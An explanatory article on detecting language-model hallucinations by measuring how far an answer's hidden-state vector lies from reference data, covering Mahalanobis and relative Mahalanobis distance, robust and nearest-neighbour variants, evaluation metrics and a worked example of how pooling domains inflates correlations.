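# Detecting LLM hallucinations by distance from the training distribution

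## What does it mean to judge an answer by its distance from the training data?

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they generate content that is factually wrong or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Density-based methods are one way to detect such content automatically. A density-based detector takes a set of reference texts that represent normal use and turns each into a vector, using numbers that the language model already computes. It then fits a probability distribution to these vectors. It converts each new answer in the same way and flags the answer if its vector falls where the reference data are sparse.

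Researchers first used this idea with classifiers, the networks that sort images or texts into fixed categories, to spot inputs unlike anything in the training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to models that write summaries and translations. The method is attractive partly because the score takes only a little extra arithmetic, since the model has already computed the vectors by the time it finishes its answer.

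### From text to a cloud of points

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and the chosen token joins the text before the next round begins. The probability of a whole answer y is therefore a product of one term per token:

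p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product is the sequence probability, and it serves as the standard cheap baseline in most experiments on hallucination detection.

A language model turns a prompt into next-token probabilities through a series of layers. At each position in the text, the model holds a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and every layer adds two updates to it. One update comes from the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and the other comes from a feed-forward network (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The vector after a given layer is called the hidden state, or embedding, at that layer. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the hidden state into one number per vocabulary token, and the softmax function rescales those numbers into probabilities.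 The last hidden state therefore completely determines the next-token probabilities, which is one reason to look there for signs of missing knowledge.

A text of fifty tokens has fifty hidden states at each layer. Ren and colleagues averaged them into one vector, so each document and each summary became a single point. Ten thousand reference documents then form a cloud of ten thousand points in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector.

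Fitting a density to that cloud means choosing a family of probability distributions and setting its parameters so that the observed points are probable. The usual choice is the Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Its parameters are the average of the points and a covariance matrix, which records how far the points spread along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The fitted Gaussian gives a density for any point, including the vector of a new text. The density is high near the middle of the cloud and lower further out. Ranking points from highest to lowest density is the same as ranking them from smallest to largest Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while accounting for the shape of the cloud.

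### The density hypothesis

Judging an answer by its distance from the training data rests on the hypothesis that models err more where they had little data to learn from, so atypical representations should signal errors. This idea is older than language models. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* applied it to networks that monitor oil flow in pipelines, naming input that differs significantly from the training data as an important potential source of errors.

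A more precise account distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where more training data would never support a better forecast than 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. However, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the exact physical state of the coin could beat 50%. Uncertainty about the same toss can therefore count as either kind, depending on what the analyst chooses to model.

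In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argued that low density can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is high for an input unlike anything in the training set and falls once that input is added, while density is low at an unfamiliar point and rises when the point joins the data. To check this, they trained image classifiers on larger and larger portions of a set of handwritten digits, to which they had added deliberately ambiguous ones. Density rose as the training set grew. The entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads probability across the classes, stayed roughly the same, as a measure of ambiguity should. *probly* (2026), a recent software toolkit, separates the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way. Ren and colleagues applied the approach to text, using distance for epistemic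 uncertainty and perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability of the tokens falls, for aleatoric uncertainty.

Density is a useful proxy only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. A network may instead map both to the same region, a failure known as feature collapse, and density then can't distinguish them. Mukhoti and colleagues saw this in two older network designs, which mapped pictures of clothing to the same region as handwritten digits. They addressed it by constraining training so that distances between vectors stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs. Language models are not usually trained with such a constraint.

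*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects epistemic uncertainty to false statements. It argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to produce something plausible and wrong. Distance should then pick out hallucinations if this argument is right, if the hidden states preserve unfamiliarity, and if the reference data fairly represent what the model learned from. Each of these conditions is an empirical question.

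*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) states that a language model's factual hidden states lie in dense regions and its hallucinated ones in sparse regions. However, the paper's detector is trained on labelled pairs of factual and hallucinated states, with an objective that pushes the hallucinated ones into the sparse regions. The success of such a detector would show that training with labels can produce this geometry, but it would be much weaker evidence that the geometry existed before that training.

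### Unfamiliar, unusual and out of distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source than the reference data. For example, a chat transcript is OOD for a model trained to summarise BBC news. An image classifier given an image from a category absent from its training data still outputs one of its existing labels. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) calls this a hallucination of the classifier. It treats each step of text generation as a classification too, with the vocabulary as the list of classes.

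However, being OOD is not the same as lying in a low-density region. An unusual but genuine BBC article may lie far from the average of BBC articles, and an OOD input can lie close to the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by Mahalanobis distance. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. The classifier had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented dogs much like cats. They argue that distance measures whether an input leads to atypical features, which an OOD input may not do.

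### What the detector scores, and against what

Some detectors score only the prompt. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, estimates whether a model has enough knowledge to answer a given query. A prompt score can be computed before the model generates an answer, but it is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it cannot distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

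Scoring the answer removes that limitation. Ren and colleagues scored both the prompt and the answer, fitting one Gaussian to input vectors and another to output vectors. A detector can also score the two as a pair. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) measures how far the hidden states of the response tokens lie from those of the prompt tokens, and treats a large distance as a sign of hallucination. Scoring an answer and scoring a pair are less distinct in models such as Llama, which process prompt and answer as one running text, because the hidden states of the answer already depend on the prompt.

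The choice of reference data matters at least as much, because it determines what counts as far. The natural candidate is the pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learned. Distance from it would match the hypothesis most closely, but developers seldom publish these corpora, and their size makes the computation impractical. Liu and colleagues add that a small sample of such a diverse corpus can easily be biased. According to *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), a model probably performs poorly on parts of its own training data, so even with full access, closeness to that data would not guarantee quality.

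Most detectors therefore measure distance from a narrower set of text. Ren and colleagues, for example, used 10,000 examples from the news dataset on which they had fine-tuned their summariser. Distance from a task dataset like this shows that a document is unlike the fine-tuning examples, but pretraining may still have included plenty of similar text.

Vazhentsev and colleagues instead had the model answer a set of training prompts, kept only the answers that passed a quality check, and used the hidden states of their tokens as the reference. A large distance then means that a new answer's hidden states differ from those of answers that passed. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but the quality check adds outside information about correctness, so the method no longer relies only on the hypothesis about scarce data.

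### What counts as a hallucination

An answer can be judged against the context supplied with the prompt, the training data, or real-world facts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman et al., 2025) distinguishes *faithfulness* hallucination, where an output departs from its instructions or context or contradicts itself, from *factuality* hallucination, where it conflicts with real-world facts or invents facts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) instead calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if the content is inconsistent with the supplied context and *extrinsic* if it is inconsistent with the training data. It treats correctness about the world as a separate matter.

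Bang and colleagues give examples about the Summer Olympics. In one, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In another, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo 2021 as the latest Games. By late 2024 that answer was false, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. Many detection experiments would count it as one. Liu and colleagues, for instance, define a hallucination as any response outside the set of correct ones.

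The Tokyo answer also shows why typicality differs from truth. Density depends on where an answer's vector lies among other vectors, not on whether the answer matches the world, so an outdated answer that repeats the training text may not look unusual.

### Other ways of catching a false answer

Density scores compete with several other families of detector:

- Probability-based scores flag answers whose tokens received low probability from the model.
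- Agreement-based methods sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement among them as a warning.
- Trained probes are small classifiers that learn, from examples labelled true or false, to predict errors from hidden states.
- Retrieval-based checkers look for evidence in a search engine or document collection and compare the answer with it.

Unlike sampling methods, a basic density score needs only one answer, and unlike probes, it can work without correctness labels. It requires access to hidden states, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a text interface. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, class it as a training-based method, since someone must fit the reference distribution before scoring.

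### How researchers grade a detector

Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and a detector ranks them from most to least risky. It places the wrong answers first, third and sixth.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. If a detector ranks ten answers from highest to lowest risk, and the three wrong ones come first, third and sixth, they outrank seven, six and four of the right answers. That is 17 of the 21 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, an AUROC of 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ordering gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

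The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how useful the same ordering is for selective generation, which means withholding the riskiest answers and keeping the rest. The table shows the share of correct answers among those that remain as the detector rejects answers one by one, alongside the share for a perfect ordering.

| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
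| Detector's order | 70% | 78% | 75% | 86% | 83% | 80% | 100% |
| Perfect order | 70% | 78% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over the ten steps from zero to nine rejections, the share of correct answers among those kept is 0.872 with the detector's order, 0.935 with the perfect order, and 0.700 with random rejection. PRR is the fraction of the possible gain over random rejection that the detector achieves: (0.872 − 0.700) / (0.935 − 0.700), or 0.73. A PRR of zero means the detector does no better than random rejection, and a negative PRR means it does worse.

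Kang and colleagues tested detectors on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. On 1,000 trivia questions, a trained probe called SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.850 and a PRR of 0.726. On school mathematics problems, a score based on the model's attention patterns had an AUROC of 0.503 and a PRR of −0.024, about what random guessing would achieve.

Researchers use both measures most often when answers are marked right or wrong. Summaries and translations usually get grades instead, and for these researchers often report a rank correlation. Kendall's tau also counts pairs. If raters gave the ten answers ten different grades, there would be 45 pairs. If the riskier answer had the lower grade in 30 pairs and the higher grade in 15, tau would be (30 − 15) / 45, or 0.33. Spearman's correlation serves the same purpose by directly correlating the answers' ranks by risk with their ranks by grade.

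All these figures depend on the rule used to decide which answers were good. Exact matching against a reference answer can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong, and a second language model used as a judge has its own biases. The same detector can therefore get different scores on the same answers in two studies that use different rules.

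## How is the distance calculated?

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) is the usual formula for measuring how far an answer's vector is from the reference data. Most alternatives are designed for cases where MD fails.

### From hidden states to a score

The developer first has to choose which hidden states to use. Ren and colleagues took them from the last layer. Their models had an encoder, which reads the source text, and a decoder, which writes the output. The document's vector came from the encoder, and the vector of the summary or translation from the decoder. For a text of T tokens with hidden states g₁ to g_T, the vector is

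h = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) / T

The next step is to estimate a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ from n reference vectors h₁ to hₙ:

μ = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

Σ = [(h₁ − μ)(h₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (hₙ − μ)(hₙ − μ)ᵀ] / n

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each dimension. Every other entry is the covariance of two dimensions, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. The score of a new vector h is then

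MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h − μ is the displacement from the mean, and the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the reference data vary little. If the dimensions were uncorrelated, the formula would square the displacement in each dimension, divide it by that dimension's variance, and add up the results. The full formula gives the square of the Mahalanobis distance. Most papers omit the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

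The link to density comes from the formula for a Gaussian. In d dimensions, the negative logarithm of its density is

−log p(h) = ½ MD(h) + ½ log |Σ| + (d/2) log 2π

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a single number that reflects the overall spread of the data. The last two terms are the same for every text, which is why MD and density give the same ranking. The scores have no fixed scale, though. Points drawn from the Gaussian itself score d on average, so a score of 10 is high in two dimensions and extraordinarily low in four thousand.

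### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the vectors have only two entries. The reference data have mean (0, 0), a variance of 1 in each dimension, and a correlation of 0.8, so they form a narrow cloud along the diagonal that runs from lower left to upper right. For a point (x, y), the formula becomes

MD = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance. However, (1, 1) scores 0.4 / 0.36, or 1.11, while (1, −1) scores 3.6 / 0.36, or 10. The fitted density is about 85 times higher at (1, 1) than at (1, −1), and fewer than one in a hundred points drawn from this Gaussian would score above 10.

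The distances differ because the cloud is stretched along the diagonal, where the data have a variance of 1.8, compared with only 0.2 across it. Both points have a squared displacement of 2. For (1, 1), all of it lies along the diagonal, so dividing by the variance gives 2 / 1.8 ≈ 1.1. For (1, −1), all of it lies across the diagonal, which gives 2 / 0.2 = 10. Neither entry of (1, −1) is unusual by itself, but it is unusual for one to be high while the other is low.

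### From image classifiers to generated text

Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed this score for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They fitted a Gaussian to each category, with separate means but a shared covariance matrix, and scored an image by its distance to the nearest category. They justified this by showing that Gaussian categories with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier's. This shows only that Gaussian features are compatible with such a classifier, and Lee and colleagues merely suggested that the features might be Gaussian.

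The score still worked well in a test of whether a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, could distinguish those photographs from pictures of house numbers. Distance in the network's final features had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for a score based on the highest class probability.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) extended the method to text classification. The task was to recognise what users of a dialogue system wanted and to detect kinds of request absent from the training data. Mahalanobis distance beat the other methods by a wide margin on all three datasets. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning, which gave familiar requests similar representations, so unfamiliar ones stood out. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) used Mahalanobis distances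 to detect unfamiliar text without class labels in the reference data.

Text generation has no natural classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to all the inputs and another to all the outputs.

### Subtracting a background distance

In the two-dimensional example, the point (3, 3) also scores 10. It is much farther from the center than (1, −1), but it lies in the direction where the reference data vary most. Mahalanobis distance rates the two points as equally atypical, although they are atypical in different ways.

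Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) distinguishes them with a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background dataset:

RMD(h) = MD(h) − MD₀(h)

MD₀ uses the same formula with the mean and covariance of the background data. Suppose these data also have mean (0, 0), but have a variance of 2 in each dimension and no correlation between dimensions, so their covariance matrix is 2I. Then MD₀ is (x² + y²) / 2, and the scores are as follows.

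| Point | Ordinary distance | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The subtraction removes the part of the distance that comes from being unusual in general. The point (3, 3) is far from both sets of data, so it loses most of its score. The point (1, −1) is unusual for the reference data but ordinary for the background data, so its score barely changes.

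RMD comes from an earlier paper on classifiers, by Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They split the Mahalanobis distance into one term per direction,

MD = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

where λ is the variance of the reference data along a direction and l is the displacement along it. Their classifier had learned the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 photographs, and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10. In the 120 directions with the greatest variance, the unfamiliar images lay further out on average. In the remaining directions, the two groups scored about the same. Those directions still made up a large part of the sum, and they blurred the difference. Subtracting a background distance brought their contribution close to zero and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In a simulation in which only one direction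 separated familiar from unfamiliar points, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1.

The benefit of RMD over plain MD seems to depend on whether the model has been fine-tuned. Ren, Fort and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, on requests to a virtual assistant. Before fine-tuning, MD reached an AUROC of 0.755 and RMD reached 0.920. After fine-tuning on the familiar requests, MD reached 0.979 and RMD 0.976. They conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. If so, the subtraction should matter most for models that have not been fine-tuned on the reference task.

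Their background was all the training classes pooled together. Ren and colleagues had no classes to pool, so they used outside text. For summarisation they used C4, a large collection of English web pages, and for translation they used a corpus of English–French sentence pairs. The choice may not matter much, since replacing the translation background with sentences from C4 gave very similar results. For output vectors, they fitted the reference Gaussian to summaries and translations written by people, but the background Gaussian to text the model generated. One reason was that text generated from unfamiliar inputs may contain more flaws and so provide a sharper contrast. The output score may therefore partly reflect the difference between human and machine writing.

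RMD also compares two densities. Apart from a constant, it equals 2 log(p₀/p), where p is the density of the vector under the reference Gaussian and p₀ is its density under the background Gaussian. Ren and colleagues read a negative score as a sign that a text is close to the reference data and a positive score as a sign that it is OOD. Because of the constant, zero is only a rough boundary. In the example, (3, 3) has a score of 1, yet its density under the reference Gaussian is twice its density under the background. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the squared terms cancel and the score becomes a weighted sum of the entries of h. A logistic regression classifier trained to separate reference text from background text has the same form.

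Agnimo and colleagues point out that a text far from both the reference data and the background gets a low score after the subtraction, so RMD can miss highly unusual text. Their software also takes the square root of each distance before subtracting, which can change the ranking. For example, suppose one text has squared distances of 100 and 90, and another has 9 and 1. The first text looks riskier if the squared distances are subtracted (10 versus 8), but the second looks riskier if the roots are subtracted (0.51 versus 2). Two studies that both report "RMD" may therefore have computed different scores.

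### Too many dimensions for the data

All these formulas need the inverse of a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate for vectors as long as those of a modern language model. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Agnimo and colleagues fitted their detectors for this model on 1,000 examples per task. A thousand points can vary in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,097 directions and the matrix has no inverse. Adding a small constant to every variance makes the matrix invertible, but the score then depends on that constant. By contrast, the translation experiments by Ren and colleagues used 100,000 examples with 512-dimensional vectors, or nearly 200 examples per dimension.

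Even with more examples than dimensions, the variance estimates can be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of 4,096 directions and the developer collects 10,000 examples. By a standard result on random matrices, the estimated variances will range from about 0.13 to 2.7. Dividing by them inflates some directions and shrinks others purely by chance.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that the smallest estimated variances in BERT and a related model, both with 768 dimensions, were around 10⁻¹². A displacement of 0.001 along a direction with that variance adds about a million to the score.

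*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that classifiers usually have too few examples to fit a covariance matrix for each class, so researchers fit one matrix for all classes. A detector for generated text already pools all its data, so it can't use this remedy. Yoo and colleagues instead proposed robust density estimation (RDE), which reduces the number of dimensions and then limits the influence of outliers.

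The reduction uses kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. The kernel version can also capture curved patterns, because it works from the similarity of each pair of vectors. Yoo and colleagues used the radial basis function

k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. They kept 100 dimensions. One side effect of this function is that a vector very far from all the reference points has a similarity near zero to each of them, so beyond some range the score stops changing.

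The protection against outliers comes from the minimum covariance determinant. A few stray reference points can pull the mean towards them and stretch the covariance, which makes other stray points look normal. The method therefore searches for the subset of reference points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, in other words the most tightly packed subset, and estimates the mean and covariance from that. By default the subset is a little over half the data, or 55% for 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. Writing h̃ for the reduced vector, and μ̂ and Σ̂ for the robust estimates, the score has the familiar form:

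RDE(h) = (h̃ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (h̃ − μ̂)

Yoo and colleagues built RDE to detect attacks that change a classifier's output by swapping words in a text while keeping its meaning. For one such attack on BERT, plain MD had an AUROC of 0.945 on long film reviews. Kernel PCA raised it to 0.968, and the robust estimate raised it further to 0.977. On short reviews, the figures were 0.798, 0.863 and 0.877. Kernel PCA accounted for most of the gain, and on news headlines the robust estimate sometimes made the results slightly worse.

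Reducing dimensions can also remove the signal. In the two-dimensional example, ordinary PCA with one dimension would keep the diagonal and drop the direction across it, so the point (1, −1) would land on the mean and score 0. The CIFAR result is more encouraging because the useful differences lay in the directions of greatest variance, but this may not hold for hallucinations.

### Layers, tokens and vector length

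The choice of layer can greatly change the result. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers of an image classifier often separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the final layer. They computed a score at every layer and averaged the scores using weights learned from validation examples. In the test with house numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.984.

Language models pose the same difficulty. Vazhentsev and colleagues computed density scores at each layer of a Llama and a Gemma model, and the results varied with the layer and the task. They also cite evidence that middle layers may suit models without a separate encoder, which include most current chatbots. They instead use a regression to combine scores from all layers, but it has to be trained on answers of known quality.

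How well the distance works also depends on how long the network has been trained. Ren, Fort and colleagues followed a network as it learned to classify DNA sequences. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, yet the AUROC of MD fell from 0.66 to 0.53. RMD improved over the same period and then levelled off.

Pooling can also hide a small error in an otherwise ordinary sentence. If an answer of fifty tokens contains one wrong date, the hidden state of that date makes up only a fiftieth of the average. Short answers also tend to look atypical when the reference texts are long, because an average over few tokens varies more than an average over many. Some researchers use only the first or last generated token, but Vazhentsev and colleagues note that the most informative token probably differs from task to task. They score each token separately and average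 the scores instead of the vectors.

In tests on image models, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that variation in the vectors' length, meaning their distance from the origin, violates the assumptions behind Mahalanobis distance and makes detection worse. To fix this, it rescales all vectors to the same length before fitting the Gaussian. Rescaling discards the information in the length, so the points (1, 1) and (3, 3) become identical.

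### When the data form several clusters

A single Gaussian has one peak, at the mean. If the reference data form several clusters, the mean may fall in the empty space between them, and the detector will rate points there as the most typical. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with half of them clustered around −3 and half around 3, and each cluster has a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A point at 3, in the middle of a cluster, scores 0.9. A point at 0 scores 0, although the true density there is about 45 times lower than at 3.

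In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) projected the encoder hidden states of translation models onto two dimensions and found several clusters instead of one. In a classifier, fitting one Gaussian per class largely solves the problem of multiple clusters. For generated text, the closest equivalent would be one Gaussian per token in the vocabulary, or per some other grouping that nobody has defined.

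Nearest-neighbour distance avoids assuming any particular shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale each vector to length 1, giving z = h/‖h‖. They then measure the ordinary distance from the new vector to every reference vector, and use the k-th smallest as the score:

r_k(h) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest reference vector. This distance still measures density, because the k nearest points lie within a small radius only when the data around the new vector is concentrated. In the example with two clusters, a point at 0 would get a high score, since few reference points lie near it. The method needs no covariance matrix, but the developer has to keep all the reference vectors and choose k, which Sun and colleagues set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

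Sun and colleagues tested whether the features of their image classifier were Gaussian within each class, and the test rejected this. They then set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average over five sets of unfamiliar images was 29.2% with nearest neighbours and 37.9% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance let fewer images through on three of the five sets, but on the other two it let through 67.7% and 83.5%, compared with 18.5% and 47.8% for nearest neighbours. Nearest-neighbour distance performed poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier, so rescaling the features also mattered.

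Darrin and colleagues apply a similar idea to the model's output probabilities, so they don't need hidden states. They average the next-token distributions over a whole answer, find the most similar average in the reference set, and use the difference between the two as the score. When the topic of the text to translate changed, for example from everyday sentences to medical documents, this score had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.78 for Mahalanobis distance. For unfamiliar kinds of dialogue, the AUROC was 0.86 against 0.84. Mahalanobis distance did better when the input was in the wrong language (0.92 against 0.88), a change large enough for even a Gaussian that describes the reference data badly to detect.

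## Does distance predict poor output when the input is unfamiliar?

Ren and colleagues tested whether relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) could distinguish unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, and good summaries and translations from bad ones. It distinguished unfamiliar texts from familiar ones in almost every setting. How well it distinguished good outputs from bad ones depended heavily on whether the outputs came from one kind of text or a mixture.

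### Recognising unfamiliar text

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a summarisation model called PEGASUS on BBC news articles with very short summaries. They then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, others from a collection of 38 news publications, personal stories from Reddit, and casual chats. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates these texts from BBC articles, regardless of the quality of the summaries.

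| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | 38 publications | Reddit stories | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMD of the output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| MD of the output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| RMD of the input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| MD of the input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |

Every distance score easily detected the stories and chats. News from another publisher was harder to detect, and perplexity failed on it, scoring below 0.5 on CNN and the Daily Mail because the model tended to assign higher probabilities to its summaries of those articles than to its summaries of BBC articles. Ren and colleagues also averaged the perplexity of ten outputs, each generated with different parts of the network switched off at random. This required ten times as much computation for generation and reached only 0.497. Nearest-neighbour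 distance between outputs reached 0.860, though the researchers did not tune the number of neighbours.

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the output score gave a clearer signal than the input score. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, which may repeat themselves or miss the subject, look very different from the human-written summaries in the reference data. For an article about a man who fled the police, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted," a common failure on CNN articles. The output score may therefore reflect bad summaries as well as unfamiliar articles.

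Ren and colleagues trained the English-to-French translation model on WMT15, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and tested it on nine other sets of sentences. On eight of them, which included medical texts, subtitles and the Koran, the RMD of the input had an AUROC between 0.798 and 0.969. On the ninth, legal text, the AUROC was 0.389 for the RMD of the input and 0.355 for the RMD of the output. The legal sentences looked more typical of the training data than held-out sentences from WMT15 did. Using sentences from web pages as the background data lowered the AUROC for the input further, to 0.269.

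Vocabulary partly explains why RMD failed to recognise the legal text as coming from another source. Of the distinct words in the legal sentences, 48.8% also appeared in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences. The model also translated legal text better than anything else. On BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, the legal translations averaged 0.781 and the held-out ones 0.674, so RMD's mistake would have helped a user who only wanted good translations.

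### From unfamiliar input to poor output

Ren and colleagues took 100 summaries from each of four sources, had three people rate the quality of each summary from 1 to 5, and used the median rating. They asked the raters to consider how informative, faithful and fluent each summary was. A low rating could therefore reflect an invented fact or a clumsy or unhelpful sentence, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about hallucination.

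The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and these ratings. A positive value means that summaries with riskier scores tended to be rated worse. The entailment check is a separate model that estimates whether the summary follows from the article.

| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Chats | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMD of the output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
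| RMD of the input | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment check | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

On BBC articles, the familiar case, the correlation between the RMD of the output and quality was only 0.053. With 100 summaries, chance can produce a correlation of about 0.13 in either direction, so this is no evidence of a relationship. Perplexity did much better on these articles, but when all four sources were pooled, the RMD of the output had the highest correlation in the table.

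Most of the change comes from differences between the sources. The average rating was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chats. A score that depended only on a text's source, and ranked the sources in that order, would correlate with quality even though it would be the same for a good summary of a chat and a bad one.

### How pooling can create a correlation

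An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in a familiar domain, 10% of them wrong, and 1,000 in an unfamiliar domain, 50% of them wrong. Every unfamiliar answer is further from the reference data than every familiar one. Within each domain, distance is unrelated to whether an answer is right, so a distance-based detector has an AUROC of 0.5 in either domain alone.

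Pooling the domains gives 600 wrong answers and 1,400 right ones, or 840,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer.

| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Wrong answer has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar domain | Familiar domain | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Familiar domain | Unfamiliar domain | 50,000 | 0 |
| Familiar domain | Familiar domain | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Unfamiliar domain | Unfamiliar domain | 250,000 | 125,000 |

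Of the 840,000 possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, the wrong answer has the higher distance score in 620,000, so the pooled AUROC is 0.74. Distance would therefore help a service that receives both familiar and unfamiliar questions, since rejecting the unfamiliar half would raise the share of correct answers from 70% to 90%. But it would not help find the 100 wrong answers among the 1,000 that remain.

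The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar answers. With the same detector and error rates, but only 100 unfamiliar answers instead of 1,000, it falls to 0.64. With 1,000 unfamiliar answers, of which 10% were wrong, against 50% in the familiar domain, it would be 0.26. Legal translation was a mild example of this reversal, because the model did better on that outside source than on its own held-out data.

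In the summarisation experiment, the RMD of the input comes close to the invented case. Its correlation with quality was near zero for three of the four sources and weak for the fourth, but 0.336 when the sources were pooled. The RMD of the output matches the invented case less closely. It had no clear relationship with quality on BBC articles, but it helped identify the worse summaries of Reddit stories and chats. This is probably because the model often broke down on those texts and produced strange-looking summaries, while on BBC articles it more often wrote normal-looking ones whose faults didn't move them far from the reference data.

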